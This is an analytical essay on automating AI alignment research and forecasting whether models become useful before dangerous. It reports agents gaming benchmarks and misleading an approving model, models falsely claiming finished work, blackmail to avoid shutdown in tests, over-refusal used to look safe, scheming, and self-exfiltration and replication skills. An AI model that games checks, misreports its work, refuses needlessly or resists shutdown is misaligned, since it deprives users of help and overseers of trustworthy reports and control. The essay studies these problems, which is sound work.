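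In two week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, agents worked on ten failures at once. They improved all ten together, but many of their attempts made the model refuse more harmless requests. On the smaller model, this was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. The highest-scoring attempt reached 48 but failed the check for these refusals, and the best one that passed scored 21.6. The researchers had given the agents this check in advance because they foresaw that refusing more is the easiest way to look safe. Without it, the search would have chosen a much less helpful model.

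A smaller trial used a model close to production quality. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, before it had received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, which covered only ten failures, while Anthropic's training has to deal with many more. Anthropic also says it did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

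### Did the agents beat human researchers?

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal for one of seven failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this isn't a direct comparison, because the humans submitted written plans for the research team to carry out and never saw a result. An idea that reduced deception but damaged the model's other abilities scored zero, and its author had no chance to fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the ability checks scored above zero, so the agents needed only a small success to win. A proper comparison would have to let people run experiments and revise their methods too.

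The agents' best score is also biased upwards, because it is the highest of about 150 noisy measurements. Suppose that every method, human or AI, truly closes 20% of the gap, and that each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of 150 scores would be about 28% on average. The researchers had about four human ideas per failure and averaged three training runs for each, which would cut the noise to 1.7 points. The best human score would then be about 22% on average. The agents would seem to win by six points even though all the methods were equally good.

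The real margin may be larger or smaller than in this example, but the bias doesn't account for the agents' improvements over the untrained models, because Chen and colleagues measured those improvements again on an unseen benchmark and in Petri. The Petri results suggest that the final part of the search achieved little. On deception, where a lower score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7.

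In another test, 30 runs began with a human idea and 30 let the agents choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. However, the agents in both groups had read the same survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one general approach, which came from an earlier paper. On deception, the best human and AI proposals were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The agents were mostly selecting, combining and adjusting ideas that people had already published. This is useful, but it may not be enough for a problem with little published research.

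Chen and colleagues also searched 1,601 runs for cheating and confirmed it in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the model that approved proposals. Some runs fell into more than one group. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the final check for cheating, and a model may overlook errors it is prone to make itself.

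An earlier version by Chen, Wen and Kirchner had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The narrower title fits the evidence better, because the agents never had to discover a new failure or decide how to measure one. The later version also says that the methods "largely" preserve general ability, a qualifier that the earlier version included in its abstract but omitted from its results section.

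### Research without a score to improve

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that a benchmark can't score. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to graphics processors to write its own paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed its papers.

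This method, which the researchers call a shadow evaluation, has advantages over ordinary peer review. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. Conference reviews are much less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

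The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents began well, with research directions close to those the authors had chosen. They then tested their hypotheses on small datasets, some of them artificial, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with time left and more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their papers fell short of the standard they had set.

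The researchers told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems, and those reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewing process never accepted a paper across dozens of revisions. But the agents mostly responded to the criticism by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. This result partly supports Leike's argument that judging research is easier than doing it. It also shows that correct criticism doesn't help much if the researcher can't act on it.

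Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were too poor for such bias to have changed the outcome, and they released one paper for other experts to judge. They also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. The second attempt had nearly all the same problems, so neither the choice of Claude nor the original software easily explains the failure.

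Chen and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in the underlying model can't explain the contrast between the two studies. The standard each study set may partly explain it, since beating a proposal that someone wrote in a day is easier than matching months of work by a research team. The two studies also organised their agents differently. Still, the agents in one study received a score after every attempt, while those in the other had to judge their own progress and misjudged it.

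Kirgis and colleagues used questions about AI research in general, so their results are only indirect evidence about alignment. Chen and colleagues warn that their own results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

### A direct scaling curve for usefulness

To forecast when models will be useful for alignment, researchers could give the same alignment project to models of different strengths and plot the results. This scaling curve would measure alignment research directly, so a forecaster wouldn't have to guess how coding ability relates to research. The neuron study produced such a curve for a single step, but nobody seems to have published one for a whole alignment project.

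The studies above can't be combined into one either. Wen and colleagues used only Claude Opus 4.6 as the researcher, and Chen and colleagues used only Claude Opus 4.8 in their main experiments. The trial with Claude Sonnet 5 had a different target model, tests and rules. Kirgis and colleagues gave two models the same question, but they also changed the agent software.

The missing experiment could start with problems like the ones Chen and colleagues used. The problems would have to be new, because newer models may have read the published solutions. Researchers would choose perhaps five models released over two years and give each the same software, working time and target model. They would also need a final test that the agents could not query, so that a model couldn't do well just by making more guesses.

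Each model would have to attempt each problem several times because scores vary between runs. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system, such as the shared forum or the literature survey, the scores changed by six to nine points, but repeated runs of the same system varied by more than that. If the standard deviation between runs is 9 points and two models truly differ by 9 points, then with eight runs of each, the expected difference would be twice its standard error, which is just about enough to detect it. Five models would need 40 runs per problem. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent, so 40 runs, each with five agents working for 48 hours, would cost about $38,000 per problem, plus the graphics processors.

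A benchmark score would be a poor final measure, because a model that recovers 0.97 of a gap has almost no room to improve. Researchers could instead measure how long skilled people would need to get the same result, by giving them the same problem, tools and feedback and recording their best score after each hour. If a model reached in two days what took people 100 hours, and its successor reached what took them 300, the gain would be threefold. Ten people working for 100 hours each would cost $150,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

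Experiments should also vary the target model, the one being studied. Neuron explanations got worse as the explained models grew, and Wen and colleagues warn that methods found on small models may fail on large ones. If stronger research models only keep up with the growing difficulty of studying larger targets, a curve based on one small target would overstate their usefulness.

Open-ended questions need a separate curve, based on shadow evaluations. Every model would have to attempt the questions before the original papers became public, and the reviewers should not know which model wrote which paper. Five models answering ten questions each would produce 50 papers, and each paper might take an expert days to review. Today's models might score only one or two out of six, which would leave a forecaster little to extrapolate from.

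Reviewers could learn more by grading each stage of the research separately: the choice of hypothesis, the choice of data, the response to criticism and the decision to abandon a failing approach. Claude Opus 4.8 seems fairly good at proposing initial directions but poor at abandoning bad ones. If grades for the weaker stages rose steadily from one model to the next, a forecaster could start to estimate when agents would produce a paper that experts accept.

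## Why might alignment research lag behind the general trend?

Models may improve more slowly at alignment research than at other work, so shifting a general capability trend by a fixed amount may not predict when they become useful for it. The main reason to suspect a lag is that alignment research includes a lot of work that people are bad at evaluating. This makes it hard for developers to train models to do the work, which would delay the date when they become useful. It also makes it hard for researchers to measure progress, so the date could pass without anyone noticing.

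### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and tasks that people misjudge

Leike introduced the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks in a 2024 post, and Bowkis and colleagues treat it as a spectrum. Proving a theorem is at the crisp end, and deciding what a research paper implies is much fuzzier. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post about evaluating models, says a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear, or because nobody can easily check whether the work has met it. Making a model honest is fuzzy for both reasons.

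Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Nobody can write an exact rule for whether a photograph contains a bus, but people can reliably tell by looking, so a developer can train a model on their answers. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a narrower group they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. Random mistakes are much less of a problem. If nine reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 98% of the time. But if all nine are misled by the same graph, they will agree on the wrong answer.

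Alignment has more of these tasks because researchers can't safely measure some of the behaviour they care about, so they have to measure something else and interpret the results. A capability researcher can change the training, run a benchmark and keep the change if the score rises. An alignment researcher might find that retraining cuts a model's lies from 1% of test conversations to 0.1%. Anyone can check those numbers, but it takes judgement to say whether the model will also lie less when it has something to gain and nobody is testing it.

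Bowkis and colleagues name two more tasks of this kind: combining many uncertain results into one estimate of risk, and deciding which research directions deserve resources.

### How a wrong safety assessment could survive review

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI agents helps people produce an overall safety assessment of the next. This assessment estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents with no hidden objective could help produce a convincing assessment that is wrong. They set aside cases where agents sabotage the research, or where the research fails and everyone knows it.

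Bowkis and colleagues start their argument with the unreliability of human judgement. In the 19th century, physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct the mistake because hypotheses in physics are easy to test. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

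A developer then trains agents on these flawed judgements, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an untrained agent makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 80. If training removes nine tenths of the errors they can catch, 8 of those remain, along with the 20 they can't. The total falls from 100 to 28, but the share that reviewers catch also falls, from 80% to 29%. Because reviewers see a tenth as many errors as before, they may think the work is ten times better.

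Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human reviewer might not think to check for that. Agents can produce more work than people have time to read. Once agents design their own metrics, a flaw in one metric will affect every later study that uses it.

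Current models sometimes produce work that looks better than it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. This is only weak evidence that models make errors nobody can see, because the testers knew the tasks were impossible and could recognise every false success. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch.

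How much several studies together reduce the risk of error depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose three studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But all three might rely on the same test, and the 10% might be the chance that the model recognises the test and behaves well only while taking it. Then the studies are either all right or all wrong, so the chance that all three are wrong is 10%.

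Intermediate cases are closer to the worst case than one might expect. Each study has a 10% chance of being wrong in every row of this table.

| How the errors are related | Chance that all three studies are wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% |
| 1% chance of a shared flaw, other errors independent | 1.1% |
| 5% chance of a shared flaw, other errors independent | 5.0% |
| All errors come from one shared flaw | 10% |

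More studies don't help if they share the same flaw. If ten studies are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong once in ten billion times. But if there is a 1% chance of a flaw that makes all ten wrong, the risk can't fall below 1%. Comparing the studies two at a time can miss the problem. With three such studies, the errors in every pair could be independent, so that both are wrong exactly 1% of the time, and all three could still be wrong together 1% of the time, which is ten times the rate under full independence.

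Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of these hidden links than human research, because the agents share weights, training data and training methods. Ten papers might all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. Engineers already use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to record which pieces of evidence depend on each other, but people can only draw the links they know about. An agent could pick out a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, though people would then have to trust its choice.

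Finally, people may discover mistakes in alignment research too late. In most fields, somebody corrects a wrong result after it leads to a failed experiment or a broken product, but a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a system whose first visible failure is a catastrophe.

This last step doesn't apply to all of alignment. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes early 2025 models that cheated on coding tests, lied, or tried to blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Researchers saw this behaviour and trained against it, and he reports that harmful actions such as blackmail fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's models from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. The argument from Bowkis and colleagues does hold for failures that appear only once a model can do serious harm. Its strength depends on what share of failures are of this kind, which nobody knows.

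### Is judging research easier than doing it?

Leike's case for automation depends on his claim that judging alignment research is easier than doing it. He gave Filan the example of a finished paper with a clever idea and good results. When Filan pointed out that experts don't agree on what good alignment research is, Leike answered that the disagreement shows the problem is hard and the field is immature.

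Peer review supports a weak version of the claim. Reviewing a paper takes much less work than writing one, and reviewers do better than chance, though not by much. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of them. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%. At that acceptance rate, disagreeing on 25% means that each committee rejected half of the papers the other accepted.

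Noisy judgement becomes a serious problem when most candidates are bad, as they might be if a model suggests many ideas. Suppose 10 of 1,000 suggestions are good, and a reviewer approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The reviewer approves 9 good suggestions and 99 bad ones, so only 8% of the approved suggestions are good. Having an equally accurate second reviewer check those 108 would raise that to 45% if the two reviewers' errors were independent, but wouldn't help if they had the same blind spots, because the second would approve all 108.

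Leike told Filan about a way to test how well people judge work. Someone plants a subtle flaw in a piece of work. Reviewers see either the original or the flawed version, chosen at random, and the researchers count how often they find the flaw with and without an AI assistant. His team had used this design in a 2022 paper on critiques written by models. The test doesn't need experts to agree on what good work looks like, because it only needs one version to be worse than the other.

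Researchers can use the same pairs to test whether the model reports every flaw it can detect. They train a copy of the model to tell flawed versions from originals, then ask the model for written critiques. If the copy recognises 90% of the flaws but the critiques mention only 60%, what Leike calls the discriminator-critique gap is 30 points.

Filan objected that the process could settle on critiques that merely sound good. People would train an assistant to write persuasive critiques, use it to train a more persuasive one, and get better at finding things that only seem like problems. Leike called this an important and valid concern, and proposed measuring it by deliberately training a deceptive model and checking whether the reviewers and their assistants catch it.

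Planted flaws can also only test for mistakes that somebody has thought of. If everyone in the field shares a mistaken assumption, nobody will plant it, and reviewers could do well on the test while missing the mistake that matters. Reviewers also need to know something about the subject. Leike said that when his team gave a bug-finding assistant to people who couldn't code, the people didn't know what to ask it.

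*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that supervising a system smarter than its supervisors is hard because they can no longer find out the right answer. Leike has a good reply. His goal is a system about as good at alignment research as his own team, and he expects the team to be able to understand its work because alignment is their field. But that doesn't answer Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that people misjudge hard, fuzzy work even when other people have done it.

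Leike's own progress report also counts against his view. His team spent a good part of 2025 applying scalable oversight (methods that use AI to help people judge difficult work) to hard fuzzy tasks, and he wrote in January 2026 that they hadn't made much progress. They didn't really know why, but their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for don't benefit from reasoning.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on how well experts judge research proposals. Ten alignment researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four people scoring each one. When the researchers worked alone, their preference between two proposals for the same question matched another researcher's only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements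 in pairs and revised their scores, after which agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49%. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

This doesn't refute Leike, whose example was a finished paper with results. A proposal has no results, and proposals that one model wrote for the same question may be too similar in quality to rank. But a team chooses its next project from proposals, so it can't avoid judging them. Leike also claims only that judging is easier than doing, and it can be much easier but still too unreliable to train a model on.

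### Carlsmith's middle position

Carlsmith thinks the answer depends on the kind of research, and he sorts research by how people check it.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a score improves | Making a model cheat less often on tests |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions, mathematics | Testing whether training on insecure code causes other bad behaviour |
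| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Working out which threats a safety plan must cover |

Whether Carlsmith counts research as conceptual depends on which checks are available. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could test it with observations and mathematics. He thinks most experimental alignment work is normal science and about as hard to evaluate as physics or biology. In some ways it is easier to do, since researchers can inspect and alter any part of a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer. He is less hopeful about conceptual research because humans have a poor record of settling questions in fields like philosophy and futurism.

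He also separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one, but the same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a researcher who reads a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. So even if people could eventually solve alignment themselves, they may be able to recognise a solution only when it comes from another person. This weakens the argument for automation that assumes they could recognise a solution from any source.

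When people can't judge a model's output, they can study how the model generalises. Carlsmith suggests training a model on physics problems of difficulty 1 and testing it on problems of difficulty 2, which people can still mark. The results are evidence about how it will do on problems of difficulty 3, which people can't mark. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can confirm that the model generalises to difficulty 3 without a way to mark the hardest problems or a much better theory of generalisation. For example, a developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design good new ones. This may not work if the existing tests don't measure honesty.

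Carlsmith's plan is to automate experimental work first, then use a lot of it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. Many of the experiments he proposes have known answers. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, or have models forecast events that happened after their training data ends.

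He is cautiously optimistic that people can reach an expert-level alignment researcher this way without major conceptual advances. He admits the safety case for such a system would be partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues think current methods fail at this step. In a debate between two AI systems, the debaters break a claim into logical steps for a human to check, but a safety assessment consists of uncertain estimates that depend on each other. They disagree mostly about how much new conceptual work the safety case needs, and no experiment has settled the question.

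Carlsmith takes some comfort from commercial incentives. Companies want models that can design products and plan research in biology. This work is hard to evaluate, as alignment research is, so companies will pay for better ways to evaluate it. But those methods might arrive late in a period of rapid AI progress, when little time is left for alignment.

### What a benchmark of usefulness would measure

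Any benchmark for fuzzy work scores a model by how often it agrees with someone's judgement, so that person's mistakes affect the scores. Baig and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with those choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance, even though both were among the best models on general benchmarks for agents. This is the clearest sign so far that research judgement lags behind the general trend, although each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

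It's possible to estimate how far the judges' mistakes hold scores down. Assume that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Agreement of 77% implies that *q* is about 87%, so a perfect judge would score only 87% on the benchmark. The researchers' first impressions had 53% agreement, which implies that *q* is about 62%. The table shows what judges of different ability would score against each set of labels.

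| How often the judge is really right | Score against the filtered labels | Score against first impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 52% |
| 90% | 79% | 60% |
| 100% | 87% | 62% |

With 92 pairs, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 7 points. If models are scored against first impressions, one could go from mediocre to excellent and its score would rise by no more than the noise. The improvement would be detectable with the filtered labels, but they leave out the close calls. Filtering also can't remove mistakes that the researchers share, so a model that avoided those mistakes would be marked wrong.

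A low score can also understate what a model can do, because the score depends on how the model is prompted and how much it reasons. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% at its highest setting. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, some models' stated probabilities moved by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for. When the researchers removed that question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, though the size of that gain is very uncertain with so few pairs.

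The model may also not be trying. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that stop early, claim to have finished and play down problems, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. It reports one person's experience, but it fits the coding results above. A model like this could be more capable than a low score suggests. A high score from human graders is no more reliable, since the model may just have learned what they like.

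Benchmarks leave out much of the fuzzy work in real projects, so the general trend overstates what models can do in any field. Part of the lag may come from comparing alignment research with this inflated trend.

### Would usefulness come later, or would people fail to notice it?

Bowkis and colleagues mostly give reasons to think that people will fail to notice whether the research is good. Even if an agent did excellent alignment research, reviewers would struggle to tell it from work that only looks excellent. Concluding that usefulness will also come later requires the further assumption that models learn fuzzy work mainly from human grading.

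If they do, a delay is likely. When labels contain random mistakes, the number needed to learn the same thing grows roughly as 1/(2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the fraction of labels that are correct. It therefore takes about nine times as many labels if they are right 62% of the time as it does if they are right 87% of the time, and few people are qualified to provide either kind. More labels would not correct a mistake that the experts share.

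Models might instead pick up research judgement from training on other tasks. People sometimes cite models' skill at writing as evidence of this. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing reliably, so developers could train for it directly. Running many experiments could also make up for some poor judgement, and Leike suggests repeating the most interesting ones several times. Repeating an experiment exposes lucky results but not flaws in its design.

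How much these problems delay usefulness depends on what the models are used for. Leike says decisions based on research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. If that fraction is 5%, automating everything else could make research up to 20 times faster, so poor taste wouldn't prevent a large speed-up. Poor taste matters more for expert-level research, where the *TASTE* scores suggest a lag but cover too few models and proposals to show how long it will be. The difficulty of checking the models' work could determine when full hand-over happens, even if they were already able to do the work.

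A laboratory could look for the cause of a lag by testing models on fuzzy tasks with known outcomes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the records of a research project that finished after the agent's training data ends, then comparing how the agent continues the work with what people did. They also suggest that agents forecast sets of related events, to test whether they can combine correlated evidence. If models got steadily better at these tasks while the scores human graders gave them stayed flat, the graders would probably be the problem. If both stayed flat as general capability rose, that would be good evidence that the models' research judgement was lagging.

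## Will models become useful for alignment before they become dangerous?

A forecast that models will become useful for alignment research in 2028 is good news if they can't do serious harm until 2032, but bad news if they can in 2027, because people would then have to control dangerous models without that help. Forecasters also need to know when AI will greatly speed up AI development, since stronger models would then arrive sooner than past trends suggest. Carlsmith describes the aim as keeping a developer's most capable system less capable than the most capable one the developer knows how to make safe. AI labour can raise that limit, but it can also make the developer's systems more capable.

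### Testing the same models for help and for danger

In 2023 Leike suggested to Filan that developers measure each model's dangerous skills and its usefulness for alignment research, then compare the two. He was concerned about models that could lie coherently, pretend to want one thing while wanting another, or exfiltrate themselves, rather than models that knew a lot of facts. To exfiltrate itself, a model would copy its own parameters out of the developer's control, perhaps by breaking through security or persuading an engineer to download them.

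To forecast which comes first, a developer has to decide what alignment score counts as useful and what escape score counts as dangerous, then estimate when models will reach each one. Comparing raw scores is not enough, because a model that scores 60% on an alignment test and 20% on an escape test might be no help to a research team and still be able to escape from weak security.

A general capability index such as Epoch's could put the thresholds for usefulness and danger on the same scale. Suppose models become dangerous 10 points above the score at which they become useful. If scores rise by 14 points a year, models would become useful almost nine months before they become dangerous. If each threshold has a standard error of 5 points and the errors are independent, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, and there is an 8% chance that models become dangerous first. With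 standard errors of 10 points, the chance is 24%. The thresholds could also move, because a developer that trains hard for one skill can improve it without raising the others as much.

The comparison also requires similar effort to elicit both skills. If a team spends months building tools to help a model attack networks and only an afternoon asking it for research ideas, the dangerous skill will seem to arrive first even if the model is equally good at both.

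### Can a model solve misalignment without being dangerous?

Filan raised an objection with Leike that no measurement can resolve. A system that automates alignment research has to be smart and creative, plan towards a goal through steps that aren't obvious, and think very well about misalignment, and that combination may itself be dangerous. Filan also asked what problems would be left for such a system to solve if people already knew how to align it.

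Leike planned to give models small tasks, which would not require long-run goals. He thought models were already more creative, on average, than most people because they can draw on the whole range of human writing. Aligning the first system would not solve the problem of aligning its far more capable successors. A superintelligence would do many more kinds of task at a much larger scale, and people would want more assurance than a set of tests can give. Leike hoped later systems might find learning methods with theoretical guarantees.

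He was also willing to use a weaker automated researcher than his team could have built. Training a model only on small tasks that people can judge might make it less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax. A company selling a chatbot may lose customers as a result. An automated alignment researcher has no customers, so it only has to be more useful than hiring more people.

Recent experiments have not tried this option. Wen et al. and Chen et al. both used general-purpose Claude models as their researchers, with whatever dangerous skills those models had. Wen et al.'s agents invented useful training methods, and one also worked out how to extract correct answers from the scoring server. Filan's objection applies strongly to designing tests for deception, because the designer has to imagine how a model could fool the test. It applies less to running experiments that someone else has specified.

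A dangerous skill does harm only if someone misuses it or the model uses it against people's wishes. Leike therefore wanted tests that could distinguish a model that is trying to help from one that is pretending to. Developers would not train models on these tests, so that a model could not pass merely because it had been rewarded for passing.

### Dangerous skills in 2026

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability, the top level in its Preparedness Framework for handling dangerous capabilities. About seven months earlier, in February, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the level below, as a precaution. Autonomous agents had already done damage before the September announcement, and The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents earlier in the year.

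The UK AI Security Institute has tested skills closer to those on Leike's list. Its *RepliBench* (2025) splits self-replication into obtaining money and computing power, exfiltrating the model's parameters, setting up copies, and keeping those copies running. The best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of 20 in their hardest versions. It still struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably. The institute concluded that the models it tested were not yet a credible threat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about the skills of models released since.

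Which came first depends on what "useful" means. If being a helpful tool is enough, usefulness came first, because alignment managers at Anthropic already valued their AI tools highly in November 2025, before OpenAI had treated any model as High for cyber capability. But if a model must do all of alignment research at an expert's level, a serious cyber capability seems to have come first. Nobody has shown that a model can do this, and the experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected the papers that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote on open-ended questions. Both conclusions rest on comparisons between different companies' models and partly on what the companies said about themselves.

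### Would faster research favour alignment?

Leike conceded in 2022 that a model that can do alignment research can probably speed up ordinary AI research too. In 2023 he told Filan there was still reason for hope. The community trying to make AI more capable was already large compared with the alignment community, so alignment would gain a lot more if both benefited equally.

Whether this follows depends on what "benefit equally" means. Suppose 1,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on alignment. The table shows how much research each field could do, measured in human researchers, if AI helped in different ways.

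| How AI helps | Capability research | Alignment research | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| Everyone works 10 times as fast | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Each field gets 1,000 AI researchers | 2,000 | 1,100 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Alignment gets 12% of 2,000 AI researchers | 2,760 | 340 | 8.1 to 1 |

An equal speed-up leaves the ratio unchanged. Leike's conclusion follows if each field gets the same number of AI researchers, but developers have to choose to divide them equally. The 12% in the last row comes from Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, in a sample week in July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, and about 12% of what it used for AI-driven research and development.

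These shares may understate the effort put into safety. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much compute as training a frontier model. Outsiders also can't check how Anthropic splits compute between capabilities and safety. METR had planned to examine this, but according to the website Globaia, Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached any conclusions.

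Leike's argument could also work if extra effort helps alignment research more than capability research. Suppose a field's rate of progress is proportional to *E*^*λ*, where *E* is its research effort and *λ* is less than 1, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate. Ten times the effort then multiplies the rate by 10^*λ*, regardless of the field's size. If *λ* is 0.5 in both fields, both go 3.2 times as fast, even though alignment is smaller. If *λ* is 0.7 in alignment and 0.4 in capability research, alignment goes 5 times as fast and capability research 2.5 times.

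So the argument needs a further premise, such as that the larger field has already used up more of its good ideas. Leike gave some support for this in 2022, when he said alignment teams had more promising projects than people to pursue them. But he told Filan it was an open question how many easy improvements in compute efficiency were left. METR's evidence from Anthropic weakly suggests that capability research still has room for progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold the company back over the next 12 months, though METR had no confidence in that conclusion.

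AI may also speed up alignment and capability research by different amounts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse at choosing goals. Capability researchers often already have a goal, such as a higher benchmark score. In the earlier worked example, making everything else 20 times faster sped up research 3.5 times if people spent 25% of their time on choosing and judging, and 6.9 times if they spent 10%. If alignment is like the 25% case and capability research is like the 10% case, *λ* would have to be about one and a half times as high in alignment to keep the ratio of their progress unchanged.

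Even if AI speeds up capabilities and alignment research equally, it can leave society less time to prepare for dangerous models. Suppose that, without AI's help, dangerous models are five years away and the alignment work they require would take ten. If AI makes both go ten times as fast, the models arrive in six months and the alignment work takes a year. The models still arrive before the alignment work is done, but governments and companies now have six months to respond instead of five years, and AI may not make them any faster.

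### How much of AI development does AI already do?

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint, Anthropic rates the work on a scale from Epoch AI, where AL0 means AI is not involved and AL5 means it works without humans. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic then counts the AI as leading.

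In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic based the ratings on its own records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that laboratories have no standard way to measure this and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

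The index doesn't measure speed. If the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude did that share instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger speed-up would have to come from work that people and Claude do together.

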